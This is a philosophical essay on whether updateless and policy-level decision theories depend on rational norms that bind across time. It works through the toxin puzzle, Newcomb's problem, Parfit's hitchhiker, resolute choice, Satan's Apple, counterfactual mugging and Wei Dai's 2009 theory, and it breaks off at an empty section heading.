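# Do updateless and policy-level decision theories need rational norms that bind across time?

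## The question and the ideas it rests on

Updateless decision theories are theories of rational choice on which an agent follows the policy that looks best from a standpoint before she receives some piece of information, and keeps following it after she receives it. On more familiar theories, she picks the act that looks best given what she has learned. The two procedures lead to the same act in nearly all everyday decisions. In the small class of cases where they differ, the updateless agent knowingly accepts a loss for the sake of a benefit that her act can no longer bring about. Wei Dai proposed the first theory under this name in 2009, though philosophers had already been arguing about plans and changes of mind for decades.

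Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells, is a small case of this kind. A billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of Ana. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight tonight she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon, the billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money. She may not make side bets or hire a hypnotist.

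Suppose Ana would give $5,000 to avoid a day like that, and that she cannot intend at midnight to do something she is sure she won't do. The best plan she can make tonight is to drink, which is worth $995,000 to her, while a plan not to drink is worth nothing. By tomorrow afternoon, the money is either in the account or it isn't, and drinking would leave her the equivalent of $5,000 worse off in both cases, so the best act is not to drink. But if Ana foresees tonight that she will reason this way tomorrow, she can't form the intention to drink, and she never gets the money. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person would drink.

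An updateless theory recommends that Ana drink. The reason might be that a plan she made last night, or would have made, binds her this afternoon. That would require a norm of rationality that connects different times, and some philosophers deny that there are any. Alternatively, the beliefs and preferences she has this afternoon might already give her sufficient reason to drink. If they do, the updateless theory doesn't need norms across time. Otherwise, it is only as secure as the norm it depends on.

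### Acts, policies and the standpoint of evaluation

Orthodox decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, ranks options by expected utility. For each state the world might be in, take the utility of what the option would lead to in that state, multiply it by the state's probability, and add up the results:

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s)

Here f is the option, s runs over the states, u measures how much the agent values an outcome, and P is her probability for each state. For example, suppose she is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. She values a dry walk without one at 10, a wet walk without one at 0, and a walk with one at 7 in any weather. If the probability of rain is 0.4, the expected utility is 6 without the umbrella and 7 with it, so taking it is the better option.

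Now suppose the walker first hears a forecast that predicts fine weather on 90% of dry days and, mistakenly, on 15% of rainy ones. The standard rule for revising probabilities is conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, you set the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. The walker's prior, meaning the probabilities she had before the evidence came in, gives 0.54 to "dry, and forecast fine" and 0.06 to "rain, and forecast fine". Hearing "fine" excludes every other possibility, and rescaling makes the probability of rain 0.06/0.60, or 0.1. Going without an umbrella is now worth 9, so she leaves it at home. Had she heard "wet", the probability of rain would have been 0.85 and she would have taken it.

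Leaving the umbrella at home is an act. A policy is a rule that gives an act for every observation the agent might make, so two forecasts and two acts allow four policies. Under the prior, always taking the umbrella is worth 7, never taking it 6, taking it only when the forecast is fine 4.8, and taking it only when the forecast is wet 8.2. An evaluation like this one is ex ante because it is made before the information arrives, while one made afterward is ex post. The best policy ex ante here gives, for each forecast, the act that is best ex post.

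That agreement has a general explanation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy anyway, and a proof in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) makes the reason visible. Write δ for a policy, z for an observation and θ for the unknown state of the world. For finitely many observations, the policy's ex ante value is

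V(δ) = Σ P(z) · E[u(δ(z), θ) | z]

which is the value of the policy's act after each observation, weighted by how probable that observation is. Suppose the best policy prescribed an inferior act after some observation with positive probability. Swapping in the better act at that one place would raise one term of the sum and leave the others alone, so the policy wasn't the best after all.

The argument assumes that the probability of each observation does not depend on the policy, and that the payoff after an observation depends only on the act the policy assigns to that observation. Ana's case violates the first assumption, because the observation "the money is in my account" is certain if her policy is to drink and impossible if it isn't. Counterfactual mugging, the thought experiment that has driven most of the later debate, violates the second, because what the agent receives if a coin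 lands one way depends on what she would do if it landed the other way. In both cases the agent's preferences stay the same, whereas a saver may resolve to save money and then prefer to spend it when payday comes.

Choosing among policies does not by itself make an agent updateless, because she may still condition on what she has observed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the word "updatelessness" rather than "policy-selection" for this reason. If Ana compares policies on the afternoon itself, given that the million has arrived, every policy comes with the million and those that include drinking also come with a day's illness, so she doesn't drink. To favour drinking, she has to evaluate the policies without conditioning on the money's arrival.

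It also matters whose standpoint counts as ex ante. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the ex ante optimal policy as the one the agent would have wanted to commit to at some "(hypothetical)" earlier time, so nobody need ever have held that standpoint.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when an agent's act is evidence about the state of the world. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the probabilities of outcomes conditional on the agent's performing it. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would tend to bring about. The standard test case for the two theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb.

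An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
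| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The prediction lies in the past, the agent cannot affect it, and causal decision theory therefore recommends both boxes. Evidential decision theory compares the expected winnings given each choice. With a predictor who is right only three times in four, Cooper and colleagues put these at $750,000 for one box and $251,000 for two. (At these payoffs anything better than 50.05% accuracy is enough to favour one box.)

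Causal decision theory thus gives its followers a plan they won't carry out. Before the predictor has examined them, they would commit to taking one box, since the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. Afterwards, they take both. Many causal theorists accept this split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that they can consider it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but still irrational to take one box. Others find the combination hard to accept. Wolfgang Schwarz considers the intuition that if one can rationally choose a plan, one should be able to rationally carry it out. He discusses how some forms of causal decision theory violate this intuition even when no relevant news arrives between the choices. When causal theorists start to favour two boxes depends on when the predictor gets her evidence. Cooper and colleagues point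 out that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist who considers the matter at any time after her own birth will favour two boxes in advance as well.

Newcomb's problem is nonetheless a poor test of updatelessness. In the standard version, the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box, so she has no observation to set aside. An evidential theorist who conditions on everything she knows still takes one box. Ana, by contrast, can look at her bank balance, which gives her an observation to set aside.

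### Norms at a time and norms across time

A time slice is an agent considered at one moment, with the beliefs, evidence and preferences she has then. One can use the term without holding the metaphysical view that people are made up of temporal parts. A synchronic norm governs how the attitudes of a single time slice fit together. Someone who is 75% confident of rain and 30% confident of no rain violates one such norm, because her probabilities sum to more than 100%. She would also pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it doesn't, and so lose $5 whether or not it rains.

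A diachronic norm governs how attitudes or choices at different times fit together. Conditionalization, in its usual form, is the best-known example:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

When a person learns E, her new probability for any hypothesis H should equal the probability she earlier gave to H on the supposition of E. Suppose the walker hears "fine" and is then 70% confident of rain. Her probabilities may be fine at each moment taken alone, since 70% and 30% sum to one, so if she is at fault, the fault is in how she changed them.

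Yet one can describe much the same pattern of belief without any fundamental norm across time. Suppose the only requirement is that her probabilities at each moment fit the total evidence she has at that moment. Her beliefs will then change in an orderly way as evidence comes in, without depending on her earlier beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a diachronic norm of this sort derived rather than fundamental. Defenders of time-slice rationality, the thesis that all rational requirements are fundamentally synchronic, want to extend this account as far as possible. An orderly sequence of choices is therefore weak evidence that a norm across time produced it.

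In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden distinguishes two forms of diachronic norm. In the narrow-scope form, if you are in state S₁ at an earlier time, you ought to be in state S₂ at a later one. In the wide-scope form, "ought" covers the whole conditional, so you ought to be such that, if you are in S₁ at the earlier time, you are in S₂ at the later one. Suppose S₁ is Ana's intending at midnight to drink, and S₂ is her drinking in the afternoon. The narrow-scope norm requires her to drink if she formed the intention, even if forming it was irrational. The wide-scope norm forbids only intending and then not drinking, so she can satisfy it either by drinking or by never having formed the intention.

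Both forms create problems for someone who wants to base updateless choice on a diachronic norm. Under the narrow-scope form, a foolish plan, or one based on absurd probabilities, would create a real requirement later. The wide-scope form avoids this because it leaves open that the plan was the mistake. But by the afternoon Ana can no longer change what she planned at midnight, so she can avoid the forbidden combination only by drinking. Hedden rejects both forms and holds that his arguments work equally well against each.

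### What "presupposing" such a norm could mean

The claim that an updateless theory presupposes a norm across time can be about the theory's rule, its justification or its benefits. A theory can involve earlier or later selves in one of these without involving them in the others.

*The rule may mention earlier attitudes.* Conditionalization does, because P₀ in its formula stands for probabilities the person actually had. An updateless rule would too if it required Ana to follow whichever plan she in fact preferred last night. That rule would not apply to someone who came into existence this afternoon with the vial in her hand. But an updateless rule could instead use probabilities that Ana works out when she decides, by asking what she should think if she set aside the news about her bank account. This version refers to no earlier attitude, so the newcomer could follow it just as well as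 Ana can.

*The justification may appeal to the authority of an earlier self.* David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, the main defenders of resolute choice, argue that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later even if it changes none of the payoffs. On such a view, Ana's decision last night has weight this afternoon because she made it. A rule can mention earlier attitudes without being justified in this way. Brian Skyrms defends conditionalization by showing that an agent who plans to revise her probabilities in any other way will bring a sure loss on herself in some specially contrived sequences of choices. The rule uses her old probabilities, but the argument for it appeals to losses and doesn't require her earlier self to have any authority. Conversely, someone might propose that Ana use only probabilities she can reconstruct now, and defend this on the ground that she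 would have bound herself to do so. The requirement would then rest on the authority of an earlier self, though an imagined one.

*The benefits may depend on later selves complying.* At midnight, Ana gains nothing from planning to drink unless she can count on herself to do it in the afternoon. Similarly, paying into a retirement fund will do someone no good if she empties it at fifty. This dependence is a fact about how the benefits arise, and a person can take account of it without believing in any norm that binds her later self. Ulysses did so when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens, because he expected his later self to disregard his present wishes entirely. A norm across time also doesn't depend on such benefits. If rationality requires people not to drop their plans without a reason, someone who idly abandons a plan to go for a walk violates that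 requirement, even if she would have enjoyed the walk no more than staying in.

An updateless theorist can therefore grant that Ana's million depends on what she does in the afternoon and still deny that she has any obligation at that point to her midnight self. The theorist must then explain what reason Ana has to drink in the afternoon, when the money is already in the bank.

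## Resolute choice and self-binding before updateless theories, 1955 to 2004

The puzzle about abandoned plans entered economics as a question about saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a man who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of years. The man gives less weight to later satisfactions, based on how far away they are rather than on the calendar date. Strotz asked whether the man would keep to his original plan if he were free to reconsider it and nothing unexpected happened.

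In general, he would not. Suppose he gives this year a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.4, and that his satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what he consumes. The best plan then divides the stock in proportion to the weights, so with 190 units he plans to consume 100, then 50, then 40. A year later he has 90 units left. The year that has just begun now has a weight of 1 and the following year 0.5, so he consumes 60 and leaves 30. He has learned nothing in the meantime. Strotz proved that the plan and the later choices always agree only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every step into the future:

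λ(t) = kᵗ

Here t is the distance from the present, λ is the weight and k is a constant. (In the example, the weight first halves and then falls by only a fifth.)

Strotz saw two sensible strategies for someone who knows this about himself. One is precommitment, or removing some of his later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. The other is consistent planning, or choosing the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz considered it irrational to follow an old plan merely because it was once the best. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers, each of whom controls the family estate until he dies and the next takes over. The brother in charge today can tie up the money in a trust, but if he doesn't, his successor has no duty to spend it as he would have liked.

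### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Later writers sorted the possible responses into three types, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Ulysses. A naive chooser assumes she can follow any path through her future choices and starts on the one that looks best now. A naive Ulysses would sail untied, expecting to hear the sirens and continue home, but would end up staying on their island. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will choose later and picks the best present act given that prediction. This is Strotz's consistent planning, and it will often lead her to bind herself if she has the means. A resolute chooser carries out the strategy she judged best at the start, even when a fresh evaluation would favour something else.

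Ulysses is a poor test of resolute choice because the song changes what he wants, and defenders of resolute choice don't ask people to be resolute under those conditions. Derek Parfit's 1984 hitchhiker case is a better test because the hitchhiker, here called Ben, wants the same things throughout. Ben's car breaks down in a desert at night. A stranger stops, but she will drive him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is there. He has no money with him, and she judges people too well for him to fool her. Suppose that reaching town is worth $1,000,000 to Ben and staying in the desert is worth nothing. Being rescued is then worth $999,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he doesn't.

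If the driver never makes a mistake, the best plan Ben can have in the desert is to pay. Once in town, he is safe whether he pays or not, and paying costs him $1,000. A naive Ben plans to pay and expects to do so, but in town he would reconsider and keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves without him. A sophisticated Ben foresees it too, so he looks for a way to bind himself. Suppose that, for a $200 fee, he can sign a contract on the spot that takes the $1,000 from his bank account when he arrives. He signs it and ends up with $998,800. If he has no way to bind himself, he stays in the desert. A resolute Ben plans to pay and carries out the plan in town without having to bind himself.

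| Ben's way of choosing | What he does in the desert | What he would do in town | What he ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay | Keep the money | $0 |
| Sophisticated, no contract available | Expects to be left behind | Keep the money | $0 |
| Sophisticated, contract available | Signs the contract | Has no choice left | $998,800 |
| Resolute | Plans to pay | Pay | $999,000 |

The driver doesn't have to predict perfectly. If she is right about Ben with probability p, he can expect $999,000p as someone who pays and $1,000,000(1 − p) as someone who doesn't. Paying has the higher expected value once p exceeds about 50.03%. At 90% accuracy, the figures are $899,100 and $100,000.

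The resolute Ben pays because of the plan he made in the desert, while an updateless Ben would also pay, but because paying is the best policy by probabilities that don't assume he has been rescued. Nearly everyone agrees that Ben is better off being the kind of person who pays. They disagree about whether he has sufficient reason to pay once he is in town and, if he does, what, if anything, his plan contributes to that reason.

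### Gauthier: the act inherits its rationality from the way of deliberating

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a case with the same structure from Hume. A farmer needs help with his harvest next week, and his neighbour will need help with hers a week later. She will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will return the favour. He has no particular feeling for her, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter to him. If he believes he will have sufficient reason not to help when the time comes, he can't give the assurance sincerely, and each harvests alone.

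One response is that the farmer should get himself to believe that returning the favour is rational. This belief would be useful but false, and acting on it would still be irrational. Parfit held a view of this kind. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference*, he argued in a later volume of essays for Gauthier that it is not always rational to act on a disposition one had good reason to acquire.

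Gauthier thinks this response depends on a mistaken parallel between action and belief. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it, so a belief can be useful and still false. He denies that actions have a comparable standard. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if a person's life goes best when she uses it, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects, and that an act is rational if rational deliberation would select it. The farmer should therefore return the favour, even though his life would go better at that point if he didn't.

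Gauthier objects that the opposing view makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim when another account avoids this. His objection doesn't refute the view, which he concedes is formally consistent. Someone who is sure that an act must be judged by its consequences from then on can accept that rational people sometimes do badly.

Gauthier does not think every assurance binds. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would be a minor inconvenience to the friend, he should break the promise. But people can't be free to drop every assurance that was less than ideal. If a buyer offers $100 for something he could have had for $50, and would refuse to pay for that reason, nobody who knows this about him will deal with him. Gauthier's test is whether the person expects, when the time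 comes, that keeping the assurance will leave him better off than if he had never given one. Ben passes this test because he would be $999,000 better off. Ana, in the toxin puzzle, would be $995,000 better off, so she passes too, and Gauthier holds that it is rational for her to drink the toxin.

Gauthier's test and an updateless rule can give different verdicts when a commitment was a good bet but turned out badly, as when a threat fails. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop, reasoning that the other will maintain it anyway, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. For the neighbour making the threat, shared upkeep is worth 10, maintaining the lane alone 4, and a ruined lane 0. A bluff would never work, but a sincere threat works nine times in ten. Threatening, and carrying out the threat if it fails, is therefore worth 9 in advance, while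 never threatening is worth 4. If the threat fails, carrying it out would leave him with 0, when he would have had 4 if he had said nothing. Carrying it out is therefore irrational by Gauthier's test, but it is still part of the best policy by the prior. Gauthier had earlier defended deterrence, and admits that his later account would make that defence mistaken.

### McClennen: coordination between a person's time slices

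In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen treats the toxin puzzle as a coordination problem between different time slices of one person, who gains the million if her evening self and her afternoon self can coordinate. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen regards the earlier self as a controlling self and the later self as not fully independent of it. The earlier self does not simply give orders, because, according to the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, one must be able to defend the plan both when making it and when acting on it. The defence is that coordination over time saves resources that both selves value, such as the $200 that the sophisticated Ben spends on his contract.

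The difficulty is that the later self benefits from the coordination whether or not he does his part. By the time Ben reaches town, he has saved the $200 and his life. He can agree that the plan was excellent and still ask what he would gain by completing it.

Gauthier and McClennen may also disagree about what Ben prefers in town. For Gauthier, Ben pays even though he would still do better by keeping the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's all-things-considered preference "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". If Ben cares about honouring commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and then he prefers to pay. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes a similar difficulty in everyday life, in which someone plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break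 and then comes to prefer watching another. Resisting seems better by her own standards, but it goes against her current preference.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* reads McClennen as saying that the plan regulates later choices by shaping the agent's preferences. If Ben's preferences have changed in this way, he wants to pay when he reaches town. This reading avoids the objection about preference, but it gives the plan a smaller part in justifying the act. Ben's time slice in town has its own preference that supports paying, and the plan only explains where that preference came from. A diachronic norm would be needed only to explain why his preferences ought to have followed the plan.

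### Bratman: stability without resoluteness

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, treats earlier plans as less binding. People need intentions about the future because deliberation takes time and they have to coordinate with others and with themselves. Intentions would be useless for this if people constantly reconsidered them. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a concert, and finds that the tickets cost more than she expected. It can be reasonable for her to go in without reconsidering, even if she would have chosen the concert had she reconsidered. Her habit of not reconsidering in such cases may serve her well over the long run.

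But Bratman says she must reconsider the plan if it is obvious to her that she would do better to drop it, even allowing for the time and effort of rethinking it. The exception is when she has some reason to distrust her own judgment. He takes the point from J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism. Smart called it "rule-worship" to follow a rule for the sake of good consequences when one can see that breaking it would have better ones.

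McClennen had argued that Bratman's own reasons support a habit of drinking the toxin, since someone with that habit would win the million. Bratman agrees that habits of reconsideration should be judged partly by how they affect coordination, but he still thinks it would be silly to drink in the afternoon, when the person can plainly see that she would gain nothing by it. By the same reasoning, Ben would keep his $1,000. In a 1999 paper discussed in Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman rejected both resolute and sophisticated choice as general theories and gave weight to whether the agent would later regret dropping the intention. Such regret gives someone resisting temptation a reason to keep her intention, but it gives the billionaire's guest no reason to drink, because she will wake up the next day healthy and glad she left the toxin alone.

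In his one concession to McClennen, Bratman conjectures that a designer building an artificial planner could install whatever strategy of reconsideration works best overall, including a resolute one. Smart's objection applies to an agent who has to justify both the habit and the particular act to herself, but the designer has to justify only the habit.

### Satan's Apple

In the hitchhiker and toxin cases, somebody examines the agent and responds to what she intends or would do. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003, published in *Mind* in 2004) describes a case in which an agent with constant preferences ruins herself without any predictor. Meacham (2010) rejects the earlier paper's appeal to binding in *Binding and Its Consequences*, which is the source of the utilities used here.

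Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: half of the apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The value of each piece to her equals its fraction of the apple. She suffers no penalty if she takes finitely many pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10 on the same scale.

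Suppose Eve is certain that her choice about piece n, worth 1/2ⁿ, will not affect her other choices. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, she will be expelled whether or not she takes this one. If she is going to take only finitely many, one more will not get her expelled. Either way, taking it leaves her better off by 1/2ⁿ. The same holds for every n, so she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10, or −9. Refusing them all would have given her 0, and stopping after the first million would have given her almost 1.

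If Eve could choose a whole set of pieces at once, she could avoid this. No set would be best, because she could improve any finite set by adding a piece, but she could pick some very large finite number and be content. She could do the same if she could bind herself in advance. An ordinary plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she is free to drop it when the next piece comes and gains a little by doing so. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who can't bind herself, and whose present choices don't influence her later ones, is rationally required to take every piece, and that people like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

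To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and caring only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. No adviser makes a mistake, but together they get Eve expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that this verdict depends on causal decision theory. If adviser 37 believes that the others think as he does, refusing his piece gives him evidence that they will refuse theirs, and an evidential theorist would count that as a reason to refuse. He would have this reason at the time he chooses, without appealing to a plan.

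A defender of norms across time could say that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational even though no single choice is. Arntzenius and colleagues answer that such a norm would have no motivational force, since people face particular decisions at particular times. Hedden later developed a similar idea about sequences of choices. Arntzenius and colleagues apply their answer to Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he happens to say "0" every time. If Fred could have formed an intention at the start that made him more likely to say "1", he was irrational at that moment not to form it. If he couldn't, he made no irrational decision.

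A resolute Eve would stop after a million pieces because that was her plan. Gauthier's test would support her, since stopping leaves her with almost 1 and having no plan would have left her with −9. Because her case involves infinitely many choices, it is hard to say how far to trust intuitions about it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* notes that agents in such cases are open to a money pump, a series of individually attractive trades that leaves them poorer, although their preferences show no obvious defect. Ben's case involves a single choice and a modest sum, but he too does badly because he has no way to bind himself.

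Arntzenius and colleagues add that rational people should welcome the capacity to bind themselves. Schwarz has since constructed an exception for one form of causal decision theory. An opaque box contains $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and a second box is empty. The agent can take only the opaque box, take both, or let a coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. She then bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If she makes the two choices separately, she takes only the opaque box, bets that the prediction was right, and collects $125. If she could fix both choices at once, she couldn't settle on that plan, because with $100 in the box she would collect $175 by taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong. The only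 plan she can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. The power to bind herself harms her here because the predictor takes it into account and is less likely to fill the box.

### The earlier self that resolute choice needs

Suppose Ben was unconscious when the driver found him. She examined him and took him to town because she concluded that he would pay her $1,000 if he woke up there safe and learned what had happened. He now wakes up in town, and she explains this and asks for the money.

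This Ben made no plan in the desert and gave nobody an assurance. Gauthier's procedure restricts a person's choice only if he has committed himself by a past act. Otherwise he should do whatever makes his life go best from now on, so Ben should keep the money. A driver who knew that Ben followed Gauthier's procedure would have left him in the desert. On McClennen's account, Ben has no earlier resolve to honour, and on Bratman's, he has no intention whose stability could matter. Resolute choice requires an earlier self who actually formed a plan, and that plan must have some claim on the person choosing now.

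A rule that selects the best policy according to the prior can still apply to this Ben, as it could to the newcomer holding the vial. Among people the driver finds unconscious, those who would pay end up with $999,000 and those who wouldn't end up with nothing. Ben can work this out after he wakes up.

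## Counterfactual mugging and the first updateless theory, 2009 to 2011

When Ben wakes up in town, he has already gained from being the kind of person who pays, because otherwise he would still be in the desert. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the person deciding has gained nothing and never will. Nesov posted it that March on LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had started a month earlier. According to Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, the site became the centre of discussion about updateless theories in the following years.

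Omega is an imaginary being who never lies and can predict what people would do. It tells Clara that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. Her choice now affects only whether she loses the $100.

Nesov rules out several reasons Clara might have for paying. She couldn't have committed herself to paying in advance, because she first heard of the arrangement after the coin had landed. She will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn her anything in a later round. She also can't justify paying on the grounds that another Clara got the money. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality has many branches in which events can turn out differently, but Nesov stipulates that this coin lands the same way in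 nearly all of them.

Before the toss, the policy of paying on tails is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once Clara knows that the coin came up tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The conflict doesn't depend on a finely balanced choice of numbers. With these sums, paying remains the better policy ex ante as long as heads has a probability above 1 in 101. If the coin is fair but Omega makes mistakes, it is enough for Omega to be right about people slightly more than 50.5% of the time.

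Clara's coin landed tails, so unlike Ana and Ben, she is worse off if she is disposed to pay. Only people who see heads profit from this disposition. Even if she had assured Omega that she would pay, Gauthier's test would release her from the assurance, since keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never given it.

Nesov's first readers disagreed about what Clara should do. One asked what she would think if Omega told her that the coin had landed heads, but that she would get nothing because she would have refused to pay on tails. She would wish she were the sort of person who pays, this reader argued, and anyone who wants to be that sort of person has to pay when asked. Another reader answered that the situation was different because Clara already knows she has lost the toss. A third compared the case to a lottery with two tickets left, one of them worth $10,000. A friend buys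 one for you while you are out, it loses, and he asks you for the $100 it cost him. Most people would feel they owed him the money. The cases differ, though, because your friend spent money on your behalf and you will want to stay friends, whereas Omega has spent nothing and Clara will never see it again.

### Why the older theories refuse

The formulas for evidential and causal decision theory in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* make it easy to see why both theories tell Clara to refuse. Evidential theory picks the option d with the highest value of

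E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]

and causal theory the one with the highest value of

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

Here U is utility, D is the decision and obs is what the agent has observed. The "do" means that the agent evaluates each option as if something outside her had fixed her decision, so the decision gives no evidence about its own causes. Both formulas include the observation, so when Clara enters "tails" as the observation, only the possibilities in which the coin landed tails remain. In those, Omega's prediction doesn't affect how much money she has. Under both theories, she then compares −$100 with $0.

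She might have decided differently in advance. For a causal theorist, this depends on whether the predictor has already examined her, as in Newcomb's problem. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that if she can commit before Omega examines her, she will commit to paying, which is then worth $4,950.

After the examination, the prediction is fixed. If r is the probability that Omega has predicted she would pay, committing to pay is worth $5,000r − $50 and not committing is worth $5,000r. She therefore declines to commit, even though she hasn't yet learned how the coin landed. An evidential theorist would still commit, since her commitment is strong evidence that Omega has predicted payment. The evidential theorist changes her mind only when she learns that the coin landed tails.

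| When Clara decides | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega examines her | Pay | Pay |
| After the examination, before she knows how the coin landed | Refuse | Pay |
| After she knows it landed tails | Refuse | Refuse |

These verdicts assume Clara is sure that she isn't a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. If she thought she might be one, paying could be the right choice under both theories even after she had heard "tails".

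*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game between a program and its exact copy in which timing matters in a similar way. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Someone who writes the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, but someone who can rewrite one of the two afterward should make that one defect.

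Strotz's consumer would stick to his plans if he discounted the future at a constant rate, but that would not help Clara, whose choice differs from her plan because she learns something. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that she should commit herself in advance if she can. They disagree about what she should do if she hasn't committed herself.

### Dai's theory of August 2009

Five months after Nesov's post, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a theory under which Clara should pay. Yudkowsky had an unpublished theory, which he called timeless decision theory, but it seemed unlikely to appear soon, so Dai combined some ideas from the site with a few new ones. The name "updateless decision theory" came later.

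Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits that records all its memories and everything it senses, and it has to return an output Y, which is its decision. The problem is to say which Y it should return. (Running S to find out is no help, because the question is what S should be.)

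The next step is to ask what follows if S returns Y on input X. Any program that runs S on X will receive Y. A program that never runs S but always gives the same output as S must also return Y on X. Dai calls these logical consequences. Functional decision theory, published in 2017, relies on a similar relation.

Dai then treats the physical world as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program its world corresponds to, so it has a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on, and preferences about how each might run. If its preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, they amount to a prior probability for each program and a utility for each way the program could run. When S receives X, it estimates for each possible Y how all the programs would run if S returned Y on X, and then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. A "mathematical intuition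 subroutine" makes these estimates, but Dai admits that nobody yet knows how it should work.

This procedure never conditionalizes on the input, but it often gives the same result as conditionalizing would. In one of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the algorithm states a probability that the next ball is red. It scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Suppose the first two balls are red. The algorithm still includes every possible order of the ten balls in its calculation, but its output on the input "red, red" affects its score only in the orders that begin with two reds. The next ball is red in three eighths of those orders, so the best output is 3/8, the same as conditionalization gives.

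The mugging is different because the output on one input affects worlds where the agent never receives that input. Dai writes the case as a short program, described here with the coin's faces relabeled to match Nesov's version. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if the output is "pay". If it lands heads, the program computes Omega's prediction of what S would return on the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay".

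The output of S on "tails" thus affects the agent's payoff whether the coin lands heads or tails. If it is "pay", the agent ends up with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, for an average of $5,050. If it is "refuse", the agent ends up with $100 in both cases. The difference is the $4,950 from Nesov's calculation. Receiving "tails" as input gives the algorithm no reason to ignore the heads branch, because the output it is choosing also affects what happens there.

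### Choosing the whole mapping at once

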